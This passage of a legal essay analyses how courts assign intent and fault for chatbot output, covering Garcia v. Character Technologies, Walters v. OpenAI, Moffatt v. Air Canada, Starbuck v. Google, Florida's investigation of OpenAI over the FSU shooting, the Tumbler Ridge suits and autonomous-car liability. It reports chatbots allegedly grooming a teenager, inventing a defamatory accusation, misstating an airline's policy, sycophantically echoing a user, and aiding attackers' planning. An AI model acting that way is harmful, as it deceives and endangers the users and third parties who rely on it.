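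The claim she rejected was intentional infliction of emotional distress. It requires outrageous conduct that is intentional or reckless and causes severe distress. Conway gave two reasons for dismissing it:

- Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact before they call conduct outrageous, and they have rejected claims based on sexually explicit comments alone. All of Sewell's contact with the characters was through a device.
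- Even if the conduct was outrageous, it was directed at Sewell and not at his mother, who was not present.

Futurism's explanation was that such a claim is difficult when the person who suffered the distress has died, but Conway did not rely on that. The claim failed before she reached intent, so she did not decide whether a company can intend what its chatbot writes. Garcia had told senators that an adult who sent Sewell the same messages would be in prison. That adult might still have defeated this civil claim, because the usual requirement of physical contact applies no matter who wrote the messages.

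Conway more readily attributed the characters' words to the company in the claim for deceptive trade practices. She accepted that developing and promoting characters that insist they are real people could be deceptive conduct by the defendants. Garcia had not specifically alleged that Sewell thought the therapist characters were licensed, but she had alleged that he believed the characters were real people, and the claim could continue on that basis.

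### What the Garcia order held about speech

The defendants argued that users have a right to receive what the chatbot produces. They did not claim any rights for the chatbot itself, though many people know the order from headlines that suggest they did, such as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Such headlines are partly right, because Conway wrote in a footnote, citing a 1983 appeal that involved a talking cat, that a chatbot is not a "person" and so the Bill of Rights does not protect it.

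In response to that argument, Conway allowed the company to assert its users' rights, just as the Supreme Court had once allowed a beer seller to challenge a law on behalf of the young men it kept from buying beer. But she wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", so the defendants could raise the question again once there was evidence.

Conway referred to users' "purported" right to receive the chatbots' "speech" and wrote that the defendants still had to show that the case involved it. A news report republished by the Free Speech Center wrongly states that she found that users have this right.

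Conway questioned whether the chatbot's output was expressive. The defendants had compared Character.AI's characters to computer-controlled characters in video games and to people talking on social media. She replied that they had to explain how the output resembled those media, and that they had failed to say "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The Supreme Court had protected games because they communicate ideas through devices such as plot and dialogue, and had recognised that a platform's selection of posts can be speech because choosing what to include is expressive.

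Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett reasoned that when a platform's staff write an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out their choice. She asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when the staff instead tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a language model decides which posts those are. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like the second case.

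This is weak support. No other justice joined Barrett's opinion, which concerned removing posts rather than writing them, and she raised the question without answering it. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal the issue early. The parties later settled, and her order does not bind other judges.

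### Whether speech needs a speaker who means it

Whether a chatbot's output is speech affects how much a family has to prove. Carelessness or a design defect may be enough if the output is not speech, but if it is protected speech, a judge may require the family to fit the case into an exception such as incitement, which depends on a speaker's intent.

Garcia's lawyers argued that speech requires an intention to express something. The defendants replied that courts ask about intention only when someone acts without words, for example to decide whether a man burning a flag was making a political point. Conway agreed that the test came from cases about conduct, but she reasoned that if courts use it to find conduct that resembles speech, speech itself must be expressive.

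A sentence can still express something to a reader even if nobody intended it to. A judge on another appeals court, in an opinion Conway quoted, wrote that pure speech has never had to carry a "particularized message". AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls Conway's doubt that chatbot output is speech surprising and unfortunate, given that the characters answer users with comments and questions. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis "cursory" and argues that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades.

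The best argument for protecting the output is that listeners have an interest in receiving it. Conway quoted Justice Scalia's remark that the First Amendment is written in terms of "speech," not speakers. If a state forbade chatbots to criticise its governor, residents would lose access to criticism they wanted to read, even though no human had composed it. A rule that protects only intended messages could allow such a law.

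The listener argument is less persuasive in Garcia's case. Sewell was himself a listener, and his mother was suing partly on behalf of his estate, so the company was citing other users' rights to defend itself against a claim brought for one of its users. Sewell was also 14. A court could protect an adult's access to political argument and still require a company to check ages before offering sexual role-play.

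The missing speaker might also be one of the people who shaped the output. A user who writes a character chooses its name and description, as a novelist would, and the company chooses how to train the model. However, Garcia alleged that custom characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data, and neither the user nor the company normally chooses a particular reply. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* would support Garcia here, because it argues that models do not intend to communicate at all.

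Relying on users' right to receive the characters' messages also lets Character.AI's maker defend the messages without claiming to have written them. If the company called them its own speech, a family could ask why it had told a child to "come home". Garcia's case had a similar tension, because she said that chatbots had groomed her son while her lawyers argued that nobody had expressed anything. The design theory reduces that tension by treating the company's choices as the wrongdoing.

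Other judges will probably have to decide the question. Law360 reported that the federal judge in California who declined to block that state's law on children's feeds was also sceptical that automated selection is speech. A feed, however, selects posts that people wrote. In the Florida State University case, a victim's widow argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that courts should hold the companies accountable.

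### Fault for an invented accusation

Defamation law has detailed rules about a speaker's state of mind. Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI in Georgia after a journalist, Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The summary included a false claim that Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. A January filing in the Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025) describes OpenAI as acting through ChatGPT, treating the company as the speaker and the program as its instrument.

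Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025, without a trial. Goldman quotes her reasoning at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. She first held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's output as fact, so it was not defamatory. Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes invents things, had seen warnings about this and established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

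She then considered fault. A private person suing for defamation generally has to prove at least negligence, while a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Cason classed Walters as a public figure but found that he could not prove either kind of fault.

Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent man would not "unleash a system on the public" that invents false statements about people, the ABA Journal reports. Cason replied that knowing it can make mistakes does not by itself make a publisher negligent. If it did, a company running a language model would be liable for every error, however careful it was, which would be strict liability. Walters had also offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently.

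On actual malice, the judge relied on unrebutted testimony from an OpenAI expert that the company had worked hard to reduce such errors. So she looked for the state of mind in OpenAI's general efforts. She could hardly have found it in the embezzlement sentence, because no employee had written it. This makes actual malice very difficult to prove for a single invented statement. Someone who reports a falsehood to OpenAI and later finds ChatGPT repeating it would have a better case, because a person at the company might then know about it.

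The ruling against Walters is narrower than Thyagarajan suggests in *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, which reports it as meaning that OpenAI cannot be liable for ChatGPT's errors. Walters admitted that he suffered no actual damage, and he had not asked for the retraction that Georgia law requires for punitive damages. Goldman thinks little can be learned from such a weak case. He also warns that if judges measure negligence by industry practice, OpenAI will probably always meet the standard, because it largely sets that practice.

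Walters's argument resembles the one in *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic*, where advocacy groups say that it is wrong to run systems nobody can reliably control. Cason's ruling suggests that their argument may fail too, though they are suing under a different law. The ruling is less of a problem for the Raines, because Walters had to prove that OpenAI was at fault for publishing a false summary, and they don't have to prove fault if a dangerous feature is treated as a product defect. The Raines also have evidence of particular choices, such as OpenAI's instructions that the chatbot keep talking, while Walters objected mainly to the release of a fallible product.

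### An airline's responsibility for its chatbot

A Canadian tribunal had already decided a case in which the customer believed the chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that stated the opposite. Moffatt paid full fare and applied for the reduced fare within days, and the airline refused.

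In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims, ruled for Moffatt (Rivers, 2024). It ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that reasonable reliance on this information caused a loss.

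Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers wrote that "in effect" this made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, an idea he called "remarkable". People often repeat his description as if it were the airline's own claim. Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

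The argument would have been weak even if a human employee had misinformed the customer, since employers are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers. Rivers decided that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its information accurate, which did not require him to ask what the program knew or meant.

He seems to have required much less evidence of carelessness than Cason did. Air Canada gave him no information about how its chatbot worked, and he did not describe what a careful airline would have done. He relied on the contradiction between the chatbot and the webpage, and on the airline's failure to explain why customers should check one part of its site against another. In practice, this comes close to making a company liable whenever its chatbot misinforms a customer about the company's policies.

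The two decisions are compatible because the users were in different positions. Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes produced false information and did not believe the summary. Moffatt asked an airline about its own fares and had no reason to doubt the answer. An airline can also check a chatbot's answers against its refund policy more easily than OpenAI can check ChatGPT's answers against every fact about every person.

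In a commentary on *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) calls the decision an "incremental development" because earlier law had concerned tools that people had programmed in advance. It was also a small-claims case in which Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and the airline relied on contract terms it did not produce. A better-prepared company might win on its terms of use, but would be unlikely to win by blaming the chatbot.

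### A chatbot's account of its maker's motives

In the most unusual ruling on intent, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on July 24, 2026. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's Bard chatbot spread false accusations of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for executing him.

Starbuck accuses people at Google of intending the harm. He says the company deliberately built bias against him into its model and that he learned this from the chatbot. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Adams called the theory "sensational" but declined to disregard it before the two sides exchanged evidence. She would not rule out that Google's AI "can review and understand its own programming".

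A chatbot's description of its maker's motives is poor evidence, because a sycophantic model may agree with a user who suggests that Google is biased against him, and it may have no information about what employees decided. If Starbuck is right about Google's motives, better evidence should exist in the model's instructions, its training data or staff messages. He can now try to obtain these, and the case could depend on what people at Google wrote.

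Adams decided the motion on ordinary principles of defamation law and did not find that the chatbot understood anything. Six days later, in a recording for the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), Eugene Volokh and a colleague discussed Delaware's unusually permissive rules on what a plaintiff must allege at the start. The same claim might not have survived in another state. Cason, by contrast, ruled after both sides had had the chance to present evidence.

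### The federal Soelberg case

On April 13, 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco refused to dismiss or pause a lawsuit against OpenAI over Stein-Erik Soelberg's killing of his mother and himself. The ruling was about which court should hear the case, as the headline of the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) suggests. Unlike Conway, who found most of Garcia's claims legally sound, the judge did not decide whether the claims were sound. Soelberg's law firm, Hagens Berman, lists the decision as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", which could be misread as a ruling that they were.

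The estate of Suzanne Adams, Soelberg's mother, sued OpenAI in California state court, and Soelberg's estate sued it in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to defer to the state case because it covered the same events. Federal judges can do this in some circumstances, but Seeborg doubted that the state case would settle everything in the federal one.

Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as writing that failure to warn depends on what risks the defendants knew or should have known about. The risk that Soelberg would hurt himself may differ from the risk that he would attack his mother, so evidence that OpenAI knew about suicidal users might help Soelberg's estate more than his mother's. Causation may also differ, because a jury could believe that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and still disagree about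 whether it caused each death.

### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin propose holding the people behind a program to objective standards, either reasonable care or strict liability, which would make much of this search for a state of mind unnecessary. They apply this to defamation, where the actual malice rule protects people who might otherwise avoid discussing public affairs for fear of being sued. A program has no such fear and no liberty to protect, so they see no reason to give its output the same protection. They would ask whether the companies that built and supplied the program had taken reasonable steps to prevent false accusations. Walters's fame would then matter much less, but he would probably still have lost, because he had no evidence of carelessness and no actual damage.

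Their second example is copyright. A company would have a defence if it had taken a set of reasonable precautions, so a court would not need to examine every output that might copy someone's work. This makes sense for millions of small infringements but fits a death less well, since a family wants to know why the company's system sent particular messages to a particular person, and a good overall safety record does not explain that.

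The argument about fear is also incomplete, because a company can fear lawsuits even if its program cannot. If OpenAI risked a lawsuit over every mistake about a politician, it might train ChatGPT to refuse questions about politicians. Users would then lose accurate answers as well as false ones, the harm the listeners' argument is meant to prevent. A duty of reasonable care is less likely to cause this than strict liability, but companies would still have to guess what a jury would consider reasonable. Goldman's worry about industry practice also applies here, since an objective standard does little if the largest defendant sets it.

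Ayres and Balkin propose that courts presume a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. If courts did so in every case, the distinction between negligence and intentional harm would disappear. But Ayres and Balkin would use the presumption only where necessary, so a judge could reserve it for laws under which nobody would otherwise be liable.

*Operational Agency* argues that courts can still find evidence of a developer's real intent. In Starbuck's case, if Google employees did set out to harm him, a judge who asked only whether the company had been careful would miss the most serious part of the accusation. Objective standards are more useful in a case like Walters's, where nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the false statement.

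Claims Journal reports that in July 2026 some Delaware officials proposed a new kind of legal entity, the AIC, which would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. An injured person could then sue the entity itself, but its ability to pay would depend on how much money its founders had put into it.

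## Whether a company can be guilty of a crime for what its chatbot said

On April 21, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University a year earlier. In his office's press release, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, he says that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". He accepts that ChatGPT is not a person. *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI* (Schneider, 2026) reports that his prosecutors are investigating whether OpenAI "bears criminal responsibility for ChatGPT's actions".

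A company's criminal guilt is harder to establish than anything the families have to show in their civil suits. Prosecutors must prove each element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and murder usually requires a guilty state of mind.

### Helping someone else commit murder

Uthmeier's comparison depends on the law about helping someone commit a crime, because ChatGPT did not shoot anyone. According to his press release, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime that another person commits or attempts may be just as responsible as that person. For example, a jury can convict a getaway driver of the robbery.

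The press release leaves out the helper's state of mind. Under Florida's standard jury instruction, the helper must have consciously intended the crime to happen, and must have done or said something meant to assist or encourage it. This is purpose, the highest level of culpability in the Model Penal Code. Knowledge alone is not enough, although jurors often infer purpose from it. If a man lends his car to a friend who has just described a robbery he is planning, jurors will probably conclude that the lender wanted to help.

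Newsday reported that prosecutors had reviewed the chat logs and believed ChatGPT gave the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, practical advice useful for the attack. Ikner faces two counts of first-degree murder, and prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty. An OpenAI spokeswoman said ChatGPT had given factual answers available from many public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity".

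Her reply deals with only part of the accusation, because Florida's rule covers aid and advice as well as encouragement. Public information can be aid too. Someone who looks up train times for a murderer, knowing why he wants them, has helped him. But people often give out ordinary facts without any criminal purpose, so a guilty purpose is harder to infer when the answers are ordinary.

### How a company commits a crime

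OpenAI, unlike ChatGPT, is a legal person, and Florida prosecutors have charged a company with murder before. In 1999 they charged SabreTech, an aircraft maintenance company, with murder and manslaughter over a ValuJet crash that killed 110 people. SabreTech later pleaded no contest to a hazardous-waste offence, and the prosecutors dropped the homicide charges.

A company has no mind of its own, so courts treat an employee's acts and intent as the company's. The US Supreme Court approved this in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), where a railway manager had paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers. Under the federal rule, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. For many offences, the Model Penal Code applies a stricter test, under which the board or a senior manager must have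 authorised or recklessly tolerated the crime.

Sometimes no single employee knows enough to be guilty. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by splitting the sum between several cheques, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals to the government. The trial judge told jurors to combine what different employees knew, and a federal appeals court upheld the bank's conviction. This theory of collective knowledge remains disputed because it could make a company guilty when no employee did anything wrong. Several courts have refused to use it to prove intent, since combining what several innocent people knew does not show a wish to harm anyone.

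A chatbot's output fits neither route easily. ChatGPT is not an employee. A judge could still treat its replies as OpenAI's own acts, as Gervais and Nay recommend, but that would establish only the act, not the intent. When a clerk commits fraud for a firm, the court attributes the clerk's actual intent to the firm. With ChatGPT, a prosecutor would first have to prove that the program had the kind of intent the law recognises, which researchers still dispute.

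Collective knowledge does not help prosecutors much either. Some employees at OpenAI may know that violent people use ChatGPT, and others may know how it answers questions about weapons, but together they know only of a general danger, not about Ikner. The information about him was in his chat log, and the appeals court in the bank's case considered what employees knew, not data that no employee had read. The Raines' lawyers want a civil court to go further and count the automated flags on Adam's messages as OpenAI's knowledge. Even if a criminal court accepted such data as knowledge, prosecutors would still need to prove purpose.

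Ayres and Balkin's presumption that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions would supply the missing intent. This fiction is tolerable for deciding who compensates a victim, but it is much harder to defend as the basis for a murder conviction, which condemns the defendant for a state of mind that somebody actually had.

Manslaughter would be a more realistic charge. In Florida it includes killing through "culpable negligence", roughly a reckless disregard for human life. Prosecutors could argue that managers had seen a grave danger and ignored it, without claiming that anyone wanted students to die. They would still have to show that this conduct caused the deaths, even though Ikner allegedly decided on his own to shoot. The judges in the Paducah case thought a similar decision would probably break the chain of causation.

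### What the prosecutors asked for

Uthmeier's public statements focused on the chatbot, but his subpoenas mostly sought information about the people behind it. Prosecutors demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten others or themselves, and on reporting crimes to the police. They also asked for organisation charts and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT on three dates, including the day of the shooting. These records could show who was responsible for handling threats and what the company had told them to do. The published list of requests doesn't include the model or its training data.

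The request for policies also covers the year after the shooting. A rule OpenAI adopted during that year might show that a stronger precaution was feasible, but it would not show what anyone knew in April 2025.

Uthmeier admitted that the investigation was "uncharted territory", and he was running for election when he announced it. Both are reasons to read the remark about murder as a political statement rather than a prediction of the charge.

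In September, Florida's attorney general proposed a new criminal law for companies with "practical control" over an AI product's design, training, deployment and safety settings, which would apply if the product took part in a crime (Reynolds, 2026, *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes*). The penalties would include fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor and a suspension of business in Florida. As Reynolds describes it, the proposal depends on control and does not mention the company's state of mind, so it would avoid the problem of intent. A company would also be guilty of a crime for a reply that its staff had tried hard to prevent, unless legislators added a defence for reasonable care.

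Florida's legislature will not consider the idea before March 2027 unless the governor calls a special session. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so the new offence could not apply to the 2025 shooting. Uthmeier's wish for a new offence may mean that he doubts the existing ones are adequate, but Reynolds says the investigation is continuing.

### The civil suits in Florida

Uthmeier also filed a civil suit against five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, in a state court in Highlands County. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and that the state is seeking up to $10,000 for each violation. The state can win on strict liability without proving knowledge or intent.

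Where the state does allege knowledge, it attributes that knowledge to people at OpenAI. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. The first numbered paragraph of his *Complaint* (2026) consists of the words "Not so" and a footnote citing OpenAI's web page on parental controls. The people who wrote that page can be asked whether they believed it.

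The case was in federal court for part of the summer. In September a judge returned it to state court for lack of jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Later that month Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* says the injunction would stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. Both demands cover far more than the Florida State shooting.

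The widow of a man who died in that shooting has brought her own suit in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. In September 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarises two of OpenAI's arguments, that it could not have known what the gunman planned and that it had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the attack.

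"Could not have known" is a stronger claim than "did not know". It is easy to believe that no employee read the messages before the shooting. Whether OpenAI could have known depends on what a careful reader would have learned from them, and on whether a reasonable company would have had software looking for warning signs. Questions that seem sinister after a shooting may have looked harmless when the user asked them one at a time.

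The argument about warning also leaves out the widow's accusation that ChatGPT helped with the planning. A duty not to help is different from a duty to call the police. If ChatGPT did help, OpenAI might have prevented that by training it to refuse, without identifying the user or contacting anybody.

Law360 also reported her October reply that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. A survivor had filed a separate federal suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026).

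### Tumbler Ridge and what the staff knew

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she opened another, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

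Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a summary of press reports and a court order, says OpenAI had flagged the first account because she described scenarios involving gun violence. Employees debated whether to tell the police and decided against it. Altman later wrote in a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

Human employees held this knowledge, so a court can examine it without a theory of machine minds. Lawyers can ask the employees what they read, what they feared and why they did not call the police. In the Florida State case, by contrast, OpenAI denies that it could have known of the plan.

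Victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and their relatives accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. Thirty new plaintiffs joined in September 2026, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the new suits were filed because OpenAI had walked away from mediation, which he called inexcusable (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province sued in October.

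OpenAI has given two kinds of reason for ending the cases. It filed dozens of motions in September, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Proctor, 2026) reports that the company's lawyers argued any legal action belonged in British Columbia. A judge could accept that argument without deciding whether anyone was at fault.

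The second reason concerns duty. In a motion that became public in a less redacted form on December 7, OpenAI denies having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI had filed the motion weeks earlier.

OpenAI has a reasonable point that its position differs from a therapist's. A therapist sees a patient repeatedly and is trained to judge threats, while a reviewer at OpenAI sees flagged messages from a stranger who may be writing a crime novel. A broad duty to warn would push companies to report many harmless users to the police. A scenario involving gun violence is also not necessarily a threat against an identifiable person, and the attack came about eight months after the ban.

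But a court could recognise a narrower duty, limited to accounts that human reviewers have already found alarming enough to ban. This would not require OpenAI to read everyone's conversations, though it might give the company a reason to review fewer accounts, because the duty would depend on what staff learned from reading them.

OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Both sides can use these totals, as they can the referrals in Adam Raine's log, but the totals don't show what the other replies contained. OpenAI also says that her use of ChatGPT fell by over 90% after she complained about its newer version, which is more useful to the company on causation.

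The aiding claim is harder for the plaintiffs than the negligence claim. In Megan Garcia's case, Judge Conway required actual knowledge of the wrongdoing for aiding and abetting. If a court applied a similar rule here, the plaintiffs would have to combine the employees' knowledge with ChatGPT's replies. The employees knew something about Van Rootselaar but, as far as public accounts show, did not help her. ChatGPT may have helped her, but it is not a person who can know anything in law. The plaintiffs would also have to show that a fear about a banned account amounted to knowledge of a crime.

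ChatGPT's replies matter in the suits, as does the decision not to call the police. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who ordered most of the quoted conversations unsealed on December 3, said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues."

| Case | Whose state of mind matters | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Florida criminal investigation | OpenAI's employees and managers | Continuing in September 2026 |
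| Florida's civil suit | Executives, for the claims of deception; nobody, for strict liability | Back in state court; injunction requested on September 28, 2026 |
| Widow's federal suit | OpenAI, which says it could not have known | Motion to dismiss in September 2026; her reply in October |
| Survivor's federal suit | OpenAI | Filed in August 2026 |
| Tumbler Ridge suits | Staff who reviewed the banned account | Motions to dismiss; unsealed filings due on December 8, 2026 |

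### The "if it were a person" test

Uthmeier's comparison, like the one Garcia and Doe made about messages to their sons, works reasonably well as a test of whether the replies were wrong. If a person should not have written them, OpenAI had a reason to stop its product from producing them.

Testing guilt by imagining a person in the chatbot's place assumes the answer, because we also have to imagine that person's state of mind. A librarian who typed the same replies, believing that the questions came from a novelist, would have committed no crime, while a friend who typed them because he wanted the attack to succeed could be guilty of murder. Their transcripts would be identical, so Uthmeier's prosecutors can reach a murder charge only by imagining someone like the friend.

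This is easy to do without noticing. Stuart and Kneer's participants were less willing to say that a robot wanted a harm than that it knew of one, and Florida's rule on helpers requires that the helper wanted the harm. Someone who reads the log after the shooting also knows why the questions were asked, and may assume the imaginary person knew too.

Even if the imaginary person in the comparison were guilty, a prosecutor would also need a rule that made OpenAI responsible for that person's intent, and the existing rule applies to employees. A jury would do better to ask what a real manager at OpenAI knew about the danger and what he did about it.

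## How fault is shared when the machine cannot be liable

Lawyers call the division of fault among several parties apportionment. Jurors cannot assign a program a percentage of the fault, so any blame they think it deserves has to go to a person or a company. Courts and psychologists faced this problem in automated-car crashes before any family sued over a chatbot.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how, when an automated system fails, the nearest operator may take the blame for events he only partly controlled. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the operator's expense.

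One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. They had no direct gauge for the water level, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters that started the accident. Newspapers mostly reported human error, meaning the operators' errors and not the designers'.

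Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot who was used to monitoring automatic systems pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. Airbus knew these sensors could ice over and had begun replacing them, but not yet on that plane. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed.

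Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technician could not see the fault, and that investigators had months to trace it before the public heard about the overdoses. An operator is more likely to be blamed soon after a widely reported accident, especially if he seems to have had a chance to prevent it.

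With a chatbot, the nearest human is the user. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that AI providers shift liability to users by keeping a "human in the loop" and disclaiming downstream harm. OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine broke its terms of use fits that description. Blaming a user is harder to justify than blaming a pilot, because pilots are trained and paid to supervise a machine.

### The death in Tempe

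On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* reports that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed it to leave emergency braking to the driver. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

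The investigators named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against drivers' complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. They also mentioned Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax supervision of self-driving car tests.

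Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The office did not explain its decision, according to Jones Day (2019). Prosecutors charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation, LAist reports.

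Elish noticed press coverage turning towards Vasquez even before the charge. About a week after the crash, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault. Vasquez was not simply a scapegoat, because watching the road was her job and she was not doing it. The stronger complaint on her behalf is that Uber had given her a job that people do badly. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* explains that drivers' minds wander during monotonous supervision, and that regaining awareness takes time they may not have in an emergency. Uber, unlike Vasquez, could have changed the braking system or watched its drivers more closely.

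### The verdict against Tesla

A year after Herzberg's death, George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour while bending down to look for his phone. The car hit a parked SUV, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The car had Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Angulo and the Benavides family settled with McGee and also sued Tesla.

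On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Florida ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). The jurors assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). CBT News divides the sum into $19.5 million in compensation for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

The plaintiffs did not need to show that Autopilot had decided anything. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), they argued that Tesla should have fitted the car with three more features: a block on using Autopilot in unsuitable places, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

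McGee's share of the fault reduced the compensation Tesla owed but not the punitive damages. If the $42.6 million in compensation was Tesla's 33% share, as the Chamber's description suggests, the jurors valued the whole loss at about $129 million. A manufacturer can therefore owe a very large judgment even when the driver bears most of the fault.

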